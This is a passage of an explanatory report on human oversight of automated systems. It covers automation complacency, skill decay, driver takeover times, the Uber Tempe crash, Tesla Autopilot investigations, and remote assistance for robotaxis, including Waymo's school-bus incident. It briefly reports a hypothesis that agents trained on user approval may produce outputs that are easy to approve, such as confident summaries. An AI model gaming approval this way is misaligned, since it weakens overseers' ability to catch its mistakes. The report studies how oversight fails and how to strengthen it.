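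People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same earlier research. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well can probably also tell when the AI is wrong. Those judging hotel reviews had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

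The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed losses on decisions, where people choose among set options, and did significantly better than that on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. But the average gain on creative tasks was small enough that it could have been chance, and only about a tenth of the measured effects came from those tasks.

In most of these experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023, a person received advice on one case at a time. Overseeing an agent that can be stopped halfway through a payment is a different task. The results are still evidence against assuming that a human check makes a system safer, especially where the machine is more accurate than the person on ordinary cases. They are weaker evidence about rare catastrophic errors, which have almost no weight in an average over many cases.

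### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill is harder to test, because the decline may take years. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

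The 19 doctors were all experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors at random to use the tool, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Differences in the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

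Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can examine them, so the person approves more with less thought and gradually loses the critical habits and knowledge of the work needed to find mistakes. They add that developers who train agents on users' approval may then reward outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries, which would weaken oversight further.

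Some parts of the thesis have much stronger support than others. Decades of experiments show that people monitor reliable automation poorly during the task itself. There is less evidence of lasting decline, and most of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people using AI rather than overseeing it. They cite the colonoscopy research and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they describe as initial evidence. Neither measured whether people became worse at catching an AI system's mistakes.

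The closest evidence Mitchell and colleagues offer comes from software developers who supervise coding agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and some felt distant from the code they had to review. This is evidence of shallow review, but it doesn't show that the developers got worse over time, because they could have reviewed shallowly from the first day. The training feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

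Direct evidence would require tracking reviewers over time. A company could plant the same kinds of errors each month in the work they review, and compare the catch rates of people who oversee agents all day with those of colleagues who still do some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues report no such trial. Their conclusion may well be right for people who stop doing the underlying work altogether, since Bainbridge's reasoning is strongest there, but they haven't shown that it holds for oversight in general.

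### What helps

If disuse causes the problem, practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly do their jobs without AI.

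Parasuraman and colleagues found some support for alternating between manual and automated control in another experiment from 1992. Participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the software for ten, and then took it back, four times over. Their performance showed no lasting drop when they returned to manual control. But each group had only six people, and we can learn little from ten-minute spells about how well a clerk would process an invoice after a year of not doing it herself.

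Planting errors for the monitor to find makes errors less rare. At airports, software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags and records whether the screener reports them. In the earlier example, adding 10 planted errors to every 1,000 real actions would raise the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct from 7% to about 47%, if her accuracy stayed the same. She would no longer feel that nearly every intervention was a mistake. The company would also learn what share of errors she catches, which it otherwise has to guess.

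Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors partly avoid this loss of trust if the software reveals each one straight after the decision and never lets it take effect. They must also resemble real errors, or the monitor will learn to find only the planted kind. The airport research that Mitchell and colleagues cite treats planted images as a measure of screeners' performance. It would be much harder to show that the images help screeners find more real weapons, because real weapons are rare.

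A reviewer can also record her own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that its answer doesn't anchor hers. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think first. In their experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than simply showing them the advice and an explanation did, though people still sometimes followed it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chooses its software by user satisfaction may reject the better one. Recording a judgement first suits a doctor reading a scan better than a clerk facing hundreds of agent actions a day, because it means doing much of the work again.

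Rotation and breaks deal with tiredness. In *Rest is best* (2015), William Helton and Paul Russell found that a rest during a vigilance task restored performance better than a switch to another task. Moving a reviewer from one screen to another may therefore help less than letting her rest. Neither rotation nor breaks will restore knowledge she has lost, and rotation among people who only review gives them no practice in the work itself.

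Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several such measures, including ones that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, such as audits and separate reviewers. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may work to satisfy the metric. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the window open longer without reading what's in it.

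Bainbridge thought some failures should not be left to human monitors. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs to build. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

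## Can a driver take back control in time?

A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, so a driver who has lost track of the road has to regain awareness quickly, or the car has to drive safely without her. At Level 2 she should already be watching the road and may get no warning when the car makes a mistake, while at Level 3 she may do something else until the car alerts her to take over.

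### From the warning to steady driving

Suppose a driver is answering a message on her phone while her Level 3 car drives itself along a motorway. The lane markings end at roadworks ahead, and the car sounds a chime. She has to hear it, look up, put the phone down, and get her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals. She also has to work out how fast she is going, what vehicles are beside her and why she needs to take over. Then she has to choose whether to brake, steer or hold the lane, act on that choice and then keep the car steady.

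These stages overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the scene. Most research nevertheless measures only the time until her first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Many experiments count a two-degree turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed by 10%, which a startled driver can do without having checked a mirror.

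Driving well again takes longer than taking back the controls. In a 2014 simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Wandering a little within the lane is harmless on an empty road, but a car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time, and the driver may have to change lanes or brake hard before her steering has settled.

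### What 129 studies measured

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. This spread is between experimental conditions, so it is a poor guide to how long the slowest individual drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite shows the same pattern. Drivers who had three seconds before the automation reached its limit took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had seven took 3.04. People with more time use some of it to check mirrors or adjust how they are sitting, so a long takeover time can be a sign of careful driving. A short one can be a sign of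 panic. In several of the experiments, drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

The clearest evidence on what lengthens a takeover comes from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
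| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or by vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The phone's effect is better supported and probably has a physical cause, since other work by Zhang's group found that moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

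Drivers improve with practice, which is a reason to be wary of the overall mean. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had taken over several times within an hour or so. A driver on the road may not have had a takeover request for months. The reported averages also leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car.

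One earlier review judged that less than seven seconds of warning was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe warning time because averages give too little information about drivers who take unusually long to respond, such as someone who has fallen asleep.

### The UN's ten-second rule

Ten seconds is also the figure in the main international rule for Level 3 cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international agreements on vehicle standards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads for long periods without the driver. The original version, in force from January 2021, applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online record of vehicle rules. An amendment raised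 the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

The car must check that the driver is available to take over. She has to be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the system checks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it finds too few, it warns her and then issues a takeover request. This demands much less of her than watching the road. A driver absorbed in a film on the car's screen can pass the check, so UNECE requires the car to suspend that screen as soon as it issues a takeover request.

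When the system can predict that it will reach its operating limits, such as at a motorway exit, it must issue a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, it issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Unless the car has a severe fault, this can start no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

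At 130 km/h, the distance covered during those ten seconds is

(130 / 3.6) × 10 ≈ 361 metres.

If the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it takes about nine seconds and another 163 metres to stop. A car whose driver never responds therefore travels more than half a kilometre after the first warning. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the total would be about 200 metres.

The car keeps driving during the ten seconds and must still brake if a lorry stops in front of it, so the driver is not expected to prevent a sudden collision. The ten seconds would be useless if she had to deal with a hazard two seconds away.

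Ten seconds is much longer than the average of 2.72 seconds and gives most alert drivers time to reach the controls and look around, but Merat's result suggests that many will still be steering less steadily than usual when the ten seconds are up. The rule also protects better against a driver who does nothing than against one who reacts badly. The car stops if she doesn't respond, but if she grabs the wheel at once and swerves, she may override the automation before she knows what is beside her.

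A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the amendment that raised the speed limit also added provisions for lane changes and for the stopping manoeuvre.

### The crash in Tempe

An Uber self-driving test car gave its operator almost no warning before it hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The operator's job was to sit behind the wheel and intervene when the software failed. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

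| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drove at about 44 mph | Began looking down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" and predicted no collision | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Down |
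| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in its path, recognised an emergency and began suppressing its braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel | At the road |

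The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded its record of her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. The software also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began, so she had to discover the emergency herself. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, the software was designed not to brake at that limit just to reduce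 the force of the impact.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Prosecutors later charged her.

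The NTSB also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, while Uber's gave 0.2 seconds. Even if the driver had not responded, the standard system's braking would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the standard system's performance, but track tests in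 Britain also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. The second operator had logged events on a laptop, and could have spotted a hazard or noticed a colleague watching television. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. That should have prompted more frequent checks, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

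### Driver assistance and Tesla's Autopilot

Uber paid and trained the people who watched its cars, but ordinary drivers do the same job in a Level 2 car, usually with no training and no colleague. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automated steering with speed control, is the best-documented example because the US road safety regulator examined 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that it was in use.

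NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, obstacle or person in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. Investigators had enough data on 109 of them to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for at least ten in 19. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take back control. The drivers in those 19 crashes had at least that long to see the hazard, but they may have had no signal that they were needed. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

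The regulator concluded that Tesla was an outlier among the makers it compared because Autopilot checked drivers' engagement only weakly while letting them use it in a wide range of conditions. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switching the automated steering off. Other makers' systems let drivers steer and then resumed by themselves, so drivers could take part in the driving without losing the assistance.

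These findings don't show whether drivers using Autopilot crash more or less often per mile than people driving unaided. Tesla receives data mainly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to US police. A review of crashes also leaves out every case where a driver intervened in time to prevent one. The review can still show that many drivers failed to respond to hazards they had time to see, which was enough for the regulator to find a safety defect.

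In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and updated their software. The update included checks for drivers who used automated steering off controlled-access highways or when approaching traffic lights and stop signs. It also allowed the feature to be suspended for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention, according to a recall description quoted by Teslarati, a news site that covers the company.

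Four months later, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and raises the concern that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the regulator ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The crash count cannot show that the update failed without a mileage figure, but the test result is stronger evidence against it.

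By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure measures installation of the new software, not whether drivers became more attentive.

### Watching the hands or the eyes

Autopilot originally checked that the driver's hands were on the steering wheel by sensing torque, the small twisting force that a hand applies. The method is cheap, and a driver whose hands are already on the wheel loses no time moving them there. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some Tesla drivers found the system easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). The regulator's crash review is stronger evidence against relying on torque, because drivers in the crashes it studied had satisfied Tesla's engagement checks and still failed to respond in time.

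Eye tracking uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know. Recordings from the Tempe crash show that the operator looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before impact, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. An alarm triggered by three seconds of looking down would have sounded during her last glance, about three seconds before impact. The average takeover takes 2.72 seconds, so the alarm might have been just in time or just too late. The earlier glances offered a much better opportunity to intervene, because repeated alarms could have led a supervisor to call her in. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisors.

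Eye tracking can fail because a driver can cover the camera or look straight at a hazard without registering it. Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze and lets her take her hands off the wheel on approved roads. The US regulator opened an investigation into it in 2024 after two fatal night-time crashes with stationary vehicles, but those crashes don't show how many others eye tracking had prevented. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars with different kinds of monitoring. Because crashes are rare, it would also count long glances away and late responses.

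The evidence favours eye tracking for detecting distraction, mainly because torque sensing has failed at it so often. Torque sensing is still useful for checking that the driver is physically ready to steer. A car with both can warn a driver who is looking ahead but has her hands full, or one who is holding the wheel but watching television, though neither method can detect whether a driver understands what she sees.

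### Keep the driver engaged, or stop relying on her

One response to these problems is to design cars that keep the driver involved throughout. People who favour this approach point out that she can recognise things that are new to the software, and that a car with a capable driver can go almost anywhere. Another UN regulation applies this approach to Level 2 systems, and UNECE states that their support must not harm road safety or the driver's control of the car. A carmaker would monitor the driver's eyes, switch the automation off on roads it cannot handle, and let her steer alongside it. On this view, the crashes that the US regulator blamed on Autopilot's weak checks on drivers are a reason to build better checks.

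The other response is to build a car that never needs the driver to rescue it. Google moved in this direction after it tested a motorway system in 2013 and filmed the people in the cars napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that the results were frightening and that the company had dropped features that needed a driver to take over. On this view, better monitoring doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is relying on the driver at all. The NTSB supports part of the argument, since it warns that people become more likely to miss a system's failures as the system improves.

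Removing the driver from the safety plan has drawbacks. The maker has to confine the car to conditions it can handle and give it a reliable safe fallback. A fallback can itself injure someone, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they are unlikely to prevent a collision a second or two away. For people outside the areas where driverless cars operate, good driver assistance may also be the only automation available.

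The takeover times settle part of this disagreement. No design should depend on a distracted driver to deal with a hazard one or two seconds away, because the average first response takes longer than that. Automatic braking has to handle those cases even in a car that keeps its driver engaged. An engaged driver is more useful for problems she can see developing, such as a lane that ends ahead or a car that keeps drifting towards the kerb.

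When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used both approaches. It put a second operator back in the car, monitored the first one's gaze, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed its own software to store a pedestrian's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber had originally suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, but it reported no increase in them after the change, at test speeds of up to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman without operator action.

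## What can remote staff do for driverless cars, and for how many?

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but the company that runs it usually employs people elsewhere who can help when it gets stuck. These remote staff can look through the car's cameras, speak to passengers or call the emergency services. Most only send the car guidance, though some can also drive it. One person can support dozens of cars on an ordinary day, but far fewer when a single event causes many cars to need help at once.

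### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the software does all the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane. With remote assistance, the car stops and requests help, and a person suggests a path around the lorry. The software checks that path against its sensor data, and can wait or reject the path if a cyclist is coming. With remote driving, the person has to notice the cyclist on her screen and brake in time.

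Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows remote staff only to advise the trucks. Interiano (2026) states in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request for advice, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Remote staff at the robotaxi company Waymo also advise its cars. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, one of them replies and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next one. The median one-way delay on the connection is 150 milliseconds from Waymo's US centres and 250 from those abroad. According to Waymo's letter to the US senator Edward Markey, the whole exchange takes seconds on average, and the car resolves most of its questions before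 anyone answers.

Like any help given on request, this does little about mistakes the car makes with high confidence. Waymo doesn't expect its remote staff to prevent sudden collisions either, but they can help after one. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo struck a student who had stepped out between queueing cars. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the curb. Koopman recommended a similar order of events after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over by itself.

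Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote advice. The picture has to reach the driver and her command has to travel back, so a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds becomes at least 300, plus her reaction time. A car at 30 mph covers 4 metres in those 300 milliseconds, or nearly 7 metres with Waymo's overseas delay. A stopped car waiting for advice loses only a fraction of a second. Delay is also why Sheridan's underwater robot made its own fast corrections.

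Tesla lets its remote staff drive as a last resort. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car a short distance at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but says that nobody has used it outside training.

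Low speed limits the damage from remote driving but hasn't prevented crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, both with an employee on board and no passengers. In July 2025, the employee asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. According to Electrek (2026), the remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third crash under remote control followed in Houston. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate because they don't know how often Tesla's staff drive remotely. But both cars in Austin hit stationary objects, which suggests that judging a car's surroundings through its cameras is hard even at low speed.

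### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars call on remote staff, per mile or per trip, and how often the staff's answer changes what the car does. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026).

The companies' letters give several reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, because the car resolves most of them alone. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional wrote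 that remote help has never contributed to a crash or near miss. Instead of a rate, it reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that its cars have improved more at getting around obstacles than at handling the other things they need help with, but they could still need help every mile or every thousand miles.

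The objection about raw counts is reasonable, but Markey had already addressed it by asking separately about the sessions that changed the car's plan. May Mobility's objection is a reason for a regulator to define a standard measure to make the numbers comparable.

Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how often remote staff help its cars. Together, the cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 remote staff could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate could be close to that or a hundred times lower, and those two rates would imply very different levels of autonomy.

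Markey's office also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. Describing the training doesn't fully address the concern about licences, because remote staff need to know American road signs when they help a car interpret one. Test results for the Philippine and American staff on the same questions would help to settle whether the difference in licences matters.

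The criticism of delay is weaker. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. When a person needs several seconds to study a scene, an extra tenth of a second is unlikely to change the result. A car can wait far longer than that for somebody to become free.

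The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubted this because of an incident in Austin. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and was preparing legislation.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a wide undivided street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

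An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

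The car had correctly stopped and sent remote staff the right question. Without an answer, it would presumably have stayed there until the bus left or its software resolved the question. The person's answer led the car to commit a traffic violation, so in this case human oversight caused the error it should have prevented.

The incident also shows the limits of a car's ability to reject advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, which will show a cyclist in the way. It is much less able to check a fact about the scene, because it requested that fact when its own interpretation was uncertain.

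Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus is loading children at 60%, and remote staff wrongly answer "No" to 1% of questions about loading buses and correctly answer "No" to 99% of questions about the others. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%.

That is a large fall, but about one in 65 of the buses a car drives past after such an answer would still be loading children. A car that treats the answer as final will go, while one that requires the chance to be below 0.1% will stay and ask somebody else. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.015% if the two people's mistakes were independent, though they may not be if both look at the same unclear picture.

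One "Yes" should be enough to keep a car stopped, because a wrong one causes only a short wait. Releasing the car should take stronger evidence, because a wrong "No" could lead to a child's death. The designers could require a second opinion, or make the car wait until its own cameras show the school bus's stop arms folding in.

The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asked whether she held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given her outdated information. She was in Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot be the explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to be the cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car left. She may also have answered too quickly. Waymo judges its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness, which could make approval fatigue worse. Planted questions with known answers would help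 to test this.

One incident can't show how often remote staff make things worse. That would require knowing how often they were right, and Waymo has kept the detailed records confidential. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in Austin by late January 2026. Waymo responded that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers. Most of the drivers who met the bus in this incident never stopped, which was worse than the Waymo's initial response.

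Later findings concern the software more than the staff. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its cars to keep them from passing school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified came after that update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry has not concluded. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

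### How many cars can one person support?

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once without harming their performance. Robotics researchers estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine works well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each car drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21. While the person helps one car, the other 20 are driving. By the time she has helped those 20, the first needs help again. The same estimate works for warehouse robots that call for help with awkward items.

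Waymo has about 43 cars for each person on duty. If all the cars were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, a car would have to drive for about 21 minutes between requests that a person answers for staff to keep up. The real requirement is lower because some cars are always parked or charging, though this is partly offset by staff who are busy with crashes and police and can't answer requests.

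The formula assumes that requests arrive at even intervals and that the person never rests. Real requests bunch together. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and one person answering, the average wait before she starts on a request is

s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average time a request takes and u is the share of her time that she is busy. With 30-second requests, the wait is 2 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and 9.5 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. A manager who assigns 21 cars to one person because the formula allows it should therefore expect long delays.

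A shared pool of remote staff like Waymo's is much more efficient than giving each person her own group of cars. If 70 people answer from one queue and each is busy 95% of the time, the same kind of model gives an average wait of only about five seconds, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. But this result depends on the cars needing help for unrelated reasons. If they all need help at once for the same reason, there won't be enough staff free and the waits will be much longer.

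Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars share 70 staff and each request takes 30 seconds. The staff can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so the fleet makes about 49 requests a minute and the staff are busy about a third of the time. Then a citywide disruption causes each car to need help after only 2 minutes of driving. The fan-out falls to 120/30 + 1 = 5 cars per person, so the staff can support only 350 of the 1,000 cars.

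With 1,000 cars on the road, the staff work without a pause but can handle only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 1,000/140 ≈ 7.1 minutes. It spends 2 of those minutes driving, half a minute receiving help and the remaining 4.6 or so waiting. At any moment, about 280 cars are moving, 70 are getting help and 650 are waiting.

The table shows how different responses would change this, assuming evenly spaced requests.

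| Response | Average wait per request | Cars moving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 minutes | 280 |
| Double the staff to 140 | 1.1 minutes | 560 |
| Let cars drive 6 minutes between requests | 0.6 minutes | 840 |
| Let cars drive 10 minutes between requests | None | About 950 |
| Cut the fleet on the road to 350 cars | None | 280 |

Taking 650 cars off the road would leave just as many moving as before, because those cars only lengthen the queue for remote staff. Reducing the number of questions the cars send works better than doubling the staff, and a company can do it faster if it has already prepared the software. The risk is that some of the eliminated questions were necessary.

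The example also leaves out that a stopped car may block the one behind it, which then needs help too. Neglect time then falls again and the wait grows.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes.

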